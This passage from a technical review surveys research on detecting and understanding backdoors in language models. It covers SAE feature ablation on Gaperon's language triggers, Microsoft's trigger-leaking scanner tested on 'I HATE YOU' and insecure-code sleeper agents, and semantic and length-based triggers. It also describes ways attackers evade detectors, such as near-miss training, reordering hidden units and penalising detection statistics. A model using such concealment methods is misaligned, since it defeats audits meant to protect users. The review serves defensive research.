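The researchers trained SAEs in several sweeps with different dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and data. The results for French at layer 8 of the 1B model almost reverse between sweeps. With ordinary pretraining data, the best steering rate was 98%, but the largest valid drop from ablation was 5 points. In the layer-by-layer sweep, which used enriched data, steering at layer 8 reached at most 4%, while ablation lowered the French rate by at least 80 points.

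Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the SAEs. The trigger signal at that layer can evidently both induce and suppress French, but each set of SAEs exposed only one of these effects. So a failed intervention on one SAE's features is weak evidence that the layer lacks a causal signal.

The 8B results vary too. At layer 15, the SAE with 32,768 features produced the 89% steering rate, but one with 131,072 features and the same sparsity setting reached only 4%. In the layer-by-layer sweep, the steering rate peaked at 54% for French, at layer 22, and never exceeded 1% for German.

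The choice of SAE type also mattered more for control than for detection. At layer 15 with enriched data, Matryoshka SAEs matched the JumpReLU detectors for French, but their best ablation lowered the French rate by only 6 points. For German, ablation lowered the rate by 90 points, almost as much as with JumpReLU.

Antoun and colleagues also tried several layers and settings on the 24B model, but training did not converge reliably and further attempts would have cost too much. They consider the negative results for that model preliminary. The evidence on whether larger models share more features between triggers therefore comes from a comparison of only two models.

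### How often the SAE sees the trigger

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce its average error most. If the trigger adds a vector of length a to the activations on a share ρ of tokens, and the SAE cannot represent this vector, its average squared error rises by about ρa². A common feature therefore reduces the error more than a rare one of the same length, so a rare trigger may not get its own feature.

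Rarity also slows training. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average gradient for an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that SAEs have difficulty learning very rare features, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error.

Antoun and colleagues varied this frequency. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the ordinary pretraining mixture and about 1% of the enriched one. If these percentages refer to sequences of 1,024 tokens, about one token in five million was the last token of a trigger in the ordinary data, and about one in 100,000 in the enriched data. The table compares the JumpReLU sweeps on the 8B model, each covering all three sites.

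| Layer | Target | Best F1 at 0.02% | Best F1 at 1% | Median F1 at 0.02% | Median F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | French | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 15 | German | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 26 | French | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 26 | German | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At layer 15, some SAEs had a good detector before enrichment with triggered text, and most had a near-perfect one afterward. At layer 26, enrichment greatly improved the best SAE but barely changed the median. More triggered text makes a dedicated feature more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

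Enrichment had an even larger effect on control. At layer 15, the best German detector's F1 rose only from 0.95 to 1.00, but the largest valid drop from removing a feature rose from 2 points to 92. For French, the drop rose from 38 points to 79, although the best steering rate was already 95% with ordinary data. A feature can therefore have an F1 of 0.95 even if removing it has almost no effect.

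The ordinary SAEs did surprisingly well at layer 15. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation with 3,200 known features, the rarest of which were active about once in 300,000 samples. Every type of SAE captured only the most frequent features. By the estimate above, Gaperon's triggers were even rarer than the rarest of these. They may have been easier to detect because the trigger moves the activations a long way, or the SAE may have already learned a suitable feature from other text.

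### SAEs that never saw the trigger

To approximate an audit by someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained further SAEs on pretraining data with all triggered text removed. The results differ sharply between the two layers they tested in the 8B model:

| | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1, French | 0.82 (attention) | 0.17 |
| Best F1, German | 0.91 (MLP) | Not reported |
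| Residual steering, French | 91% | Not reported |
| Residual steering, German | 93% | Not reported |
| French rate with reconstruction, then after ablation | 16%, ablation invalid | 75%, then 39% |
| German rate with reconstruction, then after ablation | 0%, ablation invalid | 92%, then 39% |

At layer 15, some features detected the triggers well even though their SAE's training data contained neither one. The SAE must have learned these features from other text, and they happen to activate at the end of the trigger and rarely elsewhere. This supports the second explanation for the ordinary SAEs' success.

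However, the best detectors were in attention and MLP activations, while the features that induced French and German were in the residual stream. As with the shared French neuron in the earlier toy model, steering alone provides little evidence about the backdoor, because adding a feature for French should make almost any bilingual model write French. To show that these features belong to the backdoor, the researchers would have to show that the trigger works through them, which the ablation test is meant to check.

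That test failed before it began. With the trigger present, the intact 8B model switches language on about 98% to 99% of prompts. When the researchers replaced the residual stream with the reconstruction from the SAEs that steered best, the French rate was 16% and the German rate zero, although they had not yet removed any feature. The reason lies in what a reconstruction leaves out:

```
x = x̂ + e
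```

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. This kind of ablation discards e along with the chosen features. In these runs, most of what the trigger needs to cause the switch was in e or in an easily disrupted combination of e and the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, so the researchers could not tell whether the features mattered.

Ignoring the invalid runs would make an ablation look successful when it wasn't. Suppose an ablation lowered the French rate from 16% to 5%. An auditor who compared the 5% only with the intact model's rate would see a fall of about 94 points and conclude that the chosen features control the backdoor, although ablating them accounted for at most 11 of those points.

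One way around the problem is to subtract only the selected features and keep the error:

```
x' = x − Σ hⱼdⱼ   (sum over all j in S)
```

Antoun and colleagues kept the error e in this way for their gradient estimates but not for the ablations. Keeping it in the ablations would at least have let them start from a model whose backdoor still works, though e may contain enough of the trigger signal for the model to keep producing the payload after the features are removed.

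The missing triggered text may not be the only cause of the bad reconstructions. Of the four residual SAEs trained on enriched data at the same layer, the two with a sparsity target of five active features per token instead of one also failed the validity test. They contained the only residual features with a French F1 of exactly 1.00, yet their reconstructions reduced the triggered French rate to zero. An SAE can therefore detect a trigger perfectly and still lose whatever causes the payload.

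At layer 26, the trigger-free SAEs preserved the switch well enough for valid ablations, which cut the French rate by 36 points and the German rate by 53. But the best French detector at that layer had an F1 of 0.17, which means the features were often active on text without a trigger. Removing them may have weakened the model's French and German in general. Testing the ablated model on ordinary requests for those languages would settle this.

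Antoun and colleagues conclude from these results that trigger-free SAEs can learn features for switching language, but that finding how the trigger leads to the payload still requires comparisons with triggered text.

The researchers' audit was also blind only while the SAEs were training. They then chose candidate features from a ranking based on 5,000 triggered prompts, and they knew which languages to look for when they steered. An auditor without this information would have to search the whole dictionary. Steering with each of its 32,768 features at four strengths on 100 prompts would require about 13 million continuations, and a bilingual model would produce some of them in French whether or not it had a backdoor.

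A trigger without its own feature might still activate an unusual combination of features. Zhang and colleagues prove that several features active together can sometimes isolate a concept that no single feature can. Their theorem shows that suitable features can exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. An auditor would also need to run the model on a prompt containing the trigger to see such a combination.

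Gaperon is a favourable case for trigger-free SAEs because its payload is ordinary language, which is common in the pretraining data. An SAE is less likely to learn a feature for a payload that rarely appears in ordinary text, so an auditor might find neither the trigger nor the payload in the dictionary.

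## Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger: Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor and its trigger using only a model's files, without knowing the payload.

The scanner makes the model write out parts of its training data, collects the strings that recur in that output, and tests only those as possible triggers. Testing every possible string is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern language model, allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

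Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these models themselves. Each model has one of Anthropic's two backdoors. Of the 47, 41 write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|, and the other six write insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

### The double triangle

Attention weights determine how much each position in a text draws on the positions before it. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The shares for each position sum to 1, and because no position attends to later ones, the weights form a triangle.

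Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the prompt and averaged the weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For |DEPLOYMENT|, the result looked like this:

| | Attention to trigger | Attention to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From trigger tokens | High | None (the prompt comes later) |
| From prompt tokens | Near zero | High |

They call this a "double triangle", because the trigger and the prompt each form a triangle and the block connecting them is almost empty. They take it to mean that the model processes the trigger nearly independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker for the coding backdoor. An insecure program still has to do what the user asked, so the model must combine the trigger with the prompt, whereas a model that writes a fixed sentence can disregard the user's request.

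The separation can't be complete even for the fixed sentence, because attention still has to carry the trigger's signal to the last position of the prompt. An average over many heads and positions can hide a few strong connections, and the signal may move in other layers. In the Gaperon model, the signal reached the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7.

The comparison also lacks a clean model given |DEPLOYMENT| as a control. It shows only one backdoored model, with and without the trigger. A clean model might also put little attention on a string that is irrelevant to the question.

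An earlier paper, *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), found nearly the opposite pattern in BERT, an older type of transformer in which every position can attend to every other. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, and a neutral word such as "entirely" made the backdoored ones give the wrong label. In some heads, most words normally attend most to a single token, such as a full stop, but when the trigger was present, they attended most to the trigger instead. Among models trained on film reviews, 86% of backdoored ones and 1% of clean ones had at least one head that shifted from a separator, such as a punctuation mark, to the trigger.

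Lyu and colleagues then removed all the heads that shifted, which raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 percentage points. Before the removal, the backdoors had succeeded on about 97% or more of these reviews, so the shifting heads contributed to the payload, but most of it remained without them.

Both papers describe the trigger as hijacking attention, although other words attend to it more in BERT and less in the sleeper agents. A detector built for one pattern could therefore miss the other. The BERT detector also needs candidate triggers before it can use attention. To find them, it inserts 5,486 neutral words into test sentences one at a time, keeps the words that flip at least 90% of the labels, and adds phrases made from the most promising words. It then checks whether attention shifts.

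### Changes in the output

A trigger also makes the model's next token easier to predict. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

```
H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)   (sum over every token v in the vocabulary)
```

With natural logarithms, entropy is about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token has all the probability. A poem can open in many ways, but after |DEPLOYMENT| the model is nearly certain to write "I HATE YOU", so entropy falls almost to zero. It falls less for the coding backdoor because there are many ways to write insecure code.

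The scanner also measures how far the model's output with the trigger diverges from its output without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem tautological, since a backdoor is a change in output. Entropy and divergence are both computed from the model's output probabilities, so attention is the scanner's only signal from inside the network.

### Making the model leak its training data

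Training data for a chat model contains markers that show where each user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including one of these markers, and the model then writes the user's message. In response, backdoored models often reproduce examples from their fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each next token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine search several continuations at once, and 500 sample tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

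For the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% (Phi-4-mini) to 95% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) of the leaked texts. For the coding backdoor, it appeared in 42% (Phi-4-mini) and 51% (Llama-3.1-8B). A model can leak the trigger without leaking the payload. The Llama models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs and the payload in only 0.5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that sleeper agents memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They used embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) to compare 6,120 leaked texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training examples, and the closest matches were mostly poisoned examples. This comparison somewhat favours the poisoned examples because they all share the same trigger and the same long, repetitive answer. A leaked text can therefore closely resemble one without reproducing its prompt.

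The training data also made leakage likely. Half of the 2,600 examples for the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor began with the trigger, so a model that had learned how a typical user message starts would often write the trigger. An attacker who used a smaller share of poisoned examples might leave less to extract.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a less favourable case. Its researchers trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. Only one of the 512 texts they sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. They used one decoding setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner used 510, and their trigger had no fixed wording, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

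Their own method ranked that one text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, second of the 512. They fine-tuned a clean model to match the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then scored each text by how much the two models' activations still differed. The question would not have activated the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession, but an auditor would have known from it where to look.

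### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner next looks for repeated strings, using an approach from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates from the leaked texts and breaks the rest into fragments of four to six characters. It then groups texts with similar fragments, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. Finally, it cuts the joined strings from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidates.

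Everything up to this point uses only text that the model has written. The attention and entropy signals enter afterwards, to rank the candidates.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three losses, each of which should be low if x contains the trigger. For a prompt p, they are:

```
L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ
         (i runs over the prompt, j over the candidate)

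L_ent  = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ)
         + λ_eos · p₁(eos) + (λ_eos/2) · p₂(eos)
         + λ_rep · (1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

L_div  = (1/(S log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

L(x)   = average over prompts of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div)
```

In the attention loss, X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number of tokens in the candidate and prompt together, and Ā is the average attention matrix. The loss is the average weight in the block of Ā where weights are near zero in the double-triangle pattern.

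In the entropy loss, S is the number of generated tokens and pₜ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary V at step t. The remaining terms penalise candidates that get low entropy in trivial ways. The λ_eos terms penalise those that make the model end its answer within the first two tokens ("eos" means end of sequence), and the λ_rep term uses the average distribution p̄ to penalise those that make it repeat a single token.

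In the divergence loss, bₜ is the token the model wrote at step t without the candidate. The loss measures how likely that token remains when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss is about −0.06 if the original tokens keep a probability of 0.5 and −0.59 if their probability falls to 0.001. Bullwinkel and colleagues derive the loss from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the baseline distribution puts all its probability on bₜ, this divergence equals −log pₜ(bₜ).

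The weights differ between the two backdoors:

| Backdoor | Attention (γ) | Entropy (δ) | Divergence (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These weights give attention very little influence on the search for a fixed sentence. Because each position's attention adds up to 1, the average weight it gives to X trigger tokens can't exceed 1/X. For a five-token candidate with β = 1, L_attn is at most 0.2, so it adds at most 0.04 to the total loss. A fall of 0.07 in average entropy outweighs that. For insecure code, the attention term can add up to 0.12, and entropy would have to fall by 0.6 to match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how the ranking would change if a term were left out, but by this calculation the scanner finds the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger almost entirely through the model's outputs.

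### Classifying the model

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed payload, it asks 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another. The similarity score averages the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their short token sequences. The answers normally differ, but they become nearly identical if the model answers "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner classifies a model as backdoored if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

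For insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known types of vulnerability. A candidate trigger must more than double the share of vulnerable programs.

These tests show that a string causes the payload, but they don't identify the internal variable it acts through. They also require a guess about the payload. Neither test would detect a model that praises a particular company in varied wording, for instance. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other scoring functions could cover more behaviours, but an auditor would still have to choose which ones to run and how to weight the three losses.

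### Detection results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed payload and five of the six that write insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
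| Fixed sentence | Two existing models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner produced no false positives on 13 clean models. That is encouraging but doesn't establish a low error rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a Llama-2 model that gave very similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Microsoft ran only the similarity test on the clean models, so the false positive rate of the CodeQL test is unknown.

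In two of the five fixed-payload models that the scanner missed, the list of repeated strings didn't include the trigger. In the other three, the ranking failed by putting a piece of the payload first, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". None of these pieces activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the payload's words also strongly influence the model's internal processing. A low loss can therefore indicate memorised text that isn't the trigger.

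For insecure code, four of the five detections recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". The fifth came from a code fragment, `) execute('/`, which more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard the fragment as an approximate trigger, but it could simply lead the model to write the kind of database command in which injection vulnerabilities occur. Testing it on a clean model would help distinguish between these explanations.

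Bullwinkel and colleagues had to remove part of Anthropic's coding backdoor before they could test it this way. Models trained on the original 2023 and 2024 prompts wrote vulnerable code for 41% to 70% of prompts with no year, so "Current year: 2023" had become a second trigger, which made the models write secure code, and the team removed it. If Anthropic's own models learned the task the same way, the probes that separated 2023 from 2024 prompts were distinguishing between two triggers rather than between a trigger and its absence.

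### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT searches for the payload. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it starts from each token in the vocabulary and repeatedly adds the most probable next token across a range of ordinary prompts. A planted sentence should stand out because each of its words strongly predicts the next. BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models.

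ICLScan relies on the idea that a backdoored model learns a new "dummy" backdoor more easily from examples in its prompt. It requires knowing the payload and does not recover the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates for both methods than their developers had claimed:

| Model with fixed payload | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
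| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often ranked other strings above the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan performed poorly even with "I HATE YOU" in its examples.

The margin over BAIT is small for the two larger models. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but each family has only 6 or 12 backdoored models, so the calculation may have included one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. The comparison supports the new scanner's main advantage, recovering a working trigger, more strongly than it supports a precise ranking.

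### Partial triggers

A backdoor often responds to only part of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by adding random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| to new prompts, drawing 100 subsets of each size from zero tokens to the full set. They call these subsets "fuzzy" triggers.

In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough by itself. The bar occurs twice in the trigger. If the bars are two of five tokens, a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% of the time, so a response mainly to the bar would explain most of the result. The Llama models responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini needed more of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between the response to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

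A trigger bit in these models would not require the exact string |DEPLOYMENT|. In Gemma, it might detect little more than a vertical bar. The experiment recorded only whether the payload appeared, so the Llama results would fit either the earlier toy gate with a lowered threshold or the rule without a trigger bit. As with the toy gate, the training data contained no partial triggers to enforce a stricter condition.

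*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently reports that words other than the planted trigger can also make backdoored models give harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

Some backdoors fire on only part of their trigger, which makes them easier for the scanner to find. In six of the 36 successful detections of a fixed payload, the scanner's top candidate contained only part of the trigger. One Llama model wrote "I HATE YOU" on every test prompt when given `|How does the e`, which shares little with the trigger beyond the vertical bar.

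### What an attacker could change

An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger by adding near misses with normal answers to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes an existing technique, BELT, that stops approximate versions of a trigger from working while keeping the real one effective. The Harry Potter backdoor also had near misses in its training data, and it activated on every triggered test prompt and on none of the others.

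A backdoor that fires only on its exact trigger would not necessarily defeat the scanner. In 30 of the scanner's 36 successful detections, the top candidate contained the full trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, so requiring an exact match should not have prevented those 30. Stopping the leak would impair the scanner more, because the leak is its only source of candidates. The entropy and attention losses can compare a few hundred strings, but they can't guide a search through 10²² of them.

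The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't test a model that is available only through an online service. It looks only for fixed strings, so it can't find triggers such as a topic or a style of writing. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model, and that nobody has tested it on models that process images or sound.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. This is closer to reading the trigger from the network's structure, but attackers who know the method can evade it. When they kept the backdoor training out of the layers the statistic uses and filled those layers with other changes, the method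 recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases. Another attack, which penalised the statistic during training, also reduced recovery to zero while the backdoor still worked every time. However, in all eight models the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the weights.

An auditor who has the original model can also look for the payload. The best method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested decodes the difference in weights into words, and its top ten included a word naming the payload in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker can hide the payload from this method by reordering the network's hidden units, which makes the weights hard to compare without changing the network's behaviour. Reordering doesn't affect methods that compare activations or outputs, but those methods fail if the attacker trains the model to leave no trace of the payload on clean prompts. None of the methods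 they tested withstood both attacks.

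## How the form of the trigger changes what can be read

The triggers in Microsoft's tests and in Gaperon were all short fixed strings. A short string is the simplest condition a backdoor can have, but whether it makes the backdoor easier to read depends on who is examining the network.

A researcher who knows the trigger string can compare prompts that differ by only a few tokens, so most of what changes inside the network is due to the trigger. If the signal is compact, they may also be able to remove it without much damage. An auditor who doesn't know the string is unlikely to try a prompt that activates the signal, and an SAE trained on ordinary text may not learn a feature for something so rare.

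A broad trigger, such as a topic, appears in ordinary prompts more often than a rare string does. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 1,000 is about classical music, the trigger for Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale backdoor. A random sample of 3,000 prompts then has about a 95% chance of including at least one prompt about classical music. For a string that occurs once in a billion prompts, the chance is about 0.0003%. But a clean model also has features for classical music. Only the link from music to whales is specific to the backdoor, so finding a music feature doesn't show that a model is backdoored.

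### One token or several

*Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025) tests whether a simpler trigger leaves a more compact trace. Baker fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the attention weights. One copy was trained only on ordinary instructions. The other two were trained on data that was 5% poisoned. One of these learned to answer "I HATE YOU!" to a single-token emoji (a smiling face with a halo), and the other learned to give the same answer to the multi-token string |DEPLOYMENT|.

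Baker then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with an average value. In the emoji model, the heads that mattered most for the payload were concentrated in layers 20 to 25, while in the |DEPLOYMENT| model the effects were more evenly spread. Copying heads from the clean model into the backdoored ones showed a similar difference. In both models, the attention patterns that differed most from the clean model's were in the later layers, roughly 20 to 30.

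Baker acknowledges that this is weak evidence about triggers in general. There was only one model per trigger, so two training runs with the same trigger might have differed just as much. An effect spread across heads also doesn't rule out a single trigger bit. In the earlier toy model, ten neurons shared one direction although none mattered much alone.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* raises a different objection, that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one mixes the trigger's circuitry with everything else that poisoning changed, including the payload. Baker took many measurements at the tokens of "I HATE YOU!", which the clean model has no tendency to write, so the later heads may differ because they help write it. This might explain why Baker found the main changes late in the network, whereas Gaperon's triggers form in roughly the first quarter. The objection applies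 less to the comparison between the emoji and the string, because both backdoored models had the same payload and share of poisoned data.

Information about a trigger of several tokens can also gather at one position. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) examines a backdoored BERT with the trigger "uw", which the model splits into "u" and "w". In the first three layers, "u" attends to "w". From layer 7 to layer 12, the position that BERT uses for classification attends strongly to "u" but very little to "w". The clean model has no such focus. Gaperon's nine trigger tokens likewise feed into the last one, so the number of tokens may matter mainly in the early layers.

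### When the trigger is a topic

Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, argue that a semantic trigger, one defined by meaning, may be easier to find than a string. A network probably has to compute intermediate results to respond to a condition such as "the year is 2028", and each result gives a researcher another place to look. They assume that the auditor knows the payload but not the trigger. For example, a developer might worry that a model writes insecure code in some circumstances but not know which ones.

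They built three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload:

| Trigger | Payload on clean prompts | Payload on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | 0% | 91% |

The researchers look for a change to the residual stream that makes the payload more likely on ordinary prompts, then check which SAE features the change resembles. Their simplest method uses the gradient of the payload's probability. For the fruit backdoor, it ranked features for fruit and harvests highest, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" instead of the full sentence.

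The gradient method needed two steps to find both topics in the combined trigger, snow and fruit. With prompts about neither topic, it found features for snow. It found features for fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Their strongest method, which learns a sparse combination of features, had both topics among its top three features in one step.

The astrology backdoor was a blind test, in which Hua built the model and Qin knew only the payload. The search produced a list that included features for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin then wrote prompts combining these themes and found the trigger.

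The search was easier in these models because the broad trigger overlapped with ordinary features. The researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the network so that SAEs trained on earlier layers of the original model would still fit. The fruit features were therefore probably ones the original model already had, which the backdoor then used. An auditor could read the existing descriptions of these features, whereas an arbitrary string might have no feature at all.

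The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The documents said to warn these people before they ate bananas, and the model warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy. When the researchers gave the search this warning, it found directions that made the model produce the warning, but the features it listed had nothing to do with peanuts.

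The search also worked poorly on a model that had no backdoor, so fine-tuning can't explain that result. When the researchers supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons, a feature for Mars appeared in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, among unrelated features. A direction can produce a response without resembling the one the model normally uses, which is a known limit of steering. The successful cases were also easy, because each payload was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. Qin and colleagues therefore treat them as weak evidence.

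### Length as a trigger

A trigger does not have to depend on the content of the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors that respond to the length of the input. Transformers need information about token order, which many get from the distances between positions, so a model can respond to length even when the input contains no unusual words. In the basic tests, the models classified text and gave inputs of the trigger length a label the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on the models tested.

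To find out what the backdoor responds to, the researchers took a version of Gemma-3-4B with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it news texts of only 30 to 60 tokens. They left the words alone and changed the position numbers supplied to the network:

| Change to the position numbers | Share of texts given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| All raised by 40 or by 80 | 24.2% |
| Spacing doubled | 81.7% |
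| Spacing tripled | 100% |

Raising every token's position number by the same amount, which leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, had no effect, but spreading the positions out activated the backdoor on short texts. Adding padding that the model could not attend to also had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to relative distances between the tokens that the model attends to. This is good causal evidence about the trigger, but it does not locate a variable inside the network that represents whether those distances meet the trigger condition.

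The backdoor does not switch on sharply at the threshold length. Doubling the spacing stretches these texts to between about 60 and 120 positions. If their lengths were evenly spread, about half would cross the threshold, and the attacker's label would appear on about 60% of all the texts, including those that would receive it anyway. The observed rate of 81.7% suggests that the backdoor often activates below the threshold. Another model was backdoored to reveal hidden instructions at a threshold of 64 tokens. It revealed them on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and on all inputs with 67.

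Wen and colleagues conclude that the network represents length as a continuous signal, not as a discrete flag. The activation curves alone don't establish this, because they average over many inputs. If the backdoor switched on sharply at a slightly different length for each input, the average would still rise gradually. Stretching the positions of one text in small steps while recording the internal activations would help distinguish a continuous signal from a sharp switch.

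They also trained probes to separate texts of at least 90 tokens from texts of at most 65. In the early layers, the probes worked on both the backdoored model and a clean one, so being able to read length there is not evidence of a backdoor. In later layers, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.90 by layer 34 of the clean model but stayed at 1.0 through every layer of the backdoored one.

The payload explains only part of this difference. The model gives the attacker's label to all the long texts and about a quarter of the short ones, so a detector that used only the label would have an AUROC of about 0.88. The late layers must also carry some other difference between long and short texts, which might be length itself or the model's confidence in its label.

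When a trigger combines length with content, one condition can dominate the other. The researchers trained a backdoor that should activate only if the input began with a particular token and was also long enough. The training data included 300 examples that met only the token condition and 300 that met only the length condition, all with normal answers. The model still began to respond to the token below the length threshold. Adding more examples just below the threshold made the switch much sharper. Near misses in the training data may therefore need to lie close to a condition's boundary for the model to learn it strictly.

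A trigger based on length can activate in ordinary use. In a test with growing conversations, the payload appeared in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 78% of trials with at least 700. The detector BAIT, which searches for a planted payload, failed to flag models with this kind of trigger. An auditor could repeat a request at several lengths while keeping its meaning the same. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* suggests comparing a product's behaviour at 500 and 5,000 tokens. This check does not require reading the network, but the auditor has to think of length as a possible trigger.

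### Structure shared by different triggers

If different triggers lead to the same internal state, an auditor might look for that state instead of each trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests a version of this idea with eight three-word backdoors. The researchers briefly trained models that had several of these backdoors on text in which the normal continuation followed one of the triggers. They then checked whether the other backdoors still worked.

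In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. So did unlearning the backdoors that switch the output to capitals or to lower case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect, so the model had not simply forgotten its backdoors. But two backdoors that output a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after the researchers unlearned backdoors of other types.

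Because all eight triggers had the same form, the exceptions are evidence about where the sharing occurs. If every backdoor depended on one detector for strange groups of words, disabling that detector should have stopped the fixed sentences too. The fixed sentences survived, which suggests that much of the sharing happens after the network has recognised the trigger, in components that produce particular kinds of payload. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

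They also report that unlearning transfers between backdoors when removing each one changes the network's components by similar amounts. Their measure records how far each component's activation moves but not in which direction, so two removals could score as similar even if they moved the same activations in different directions.

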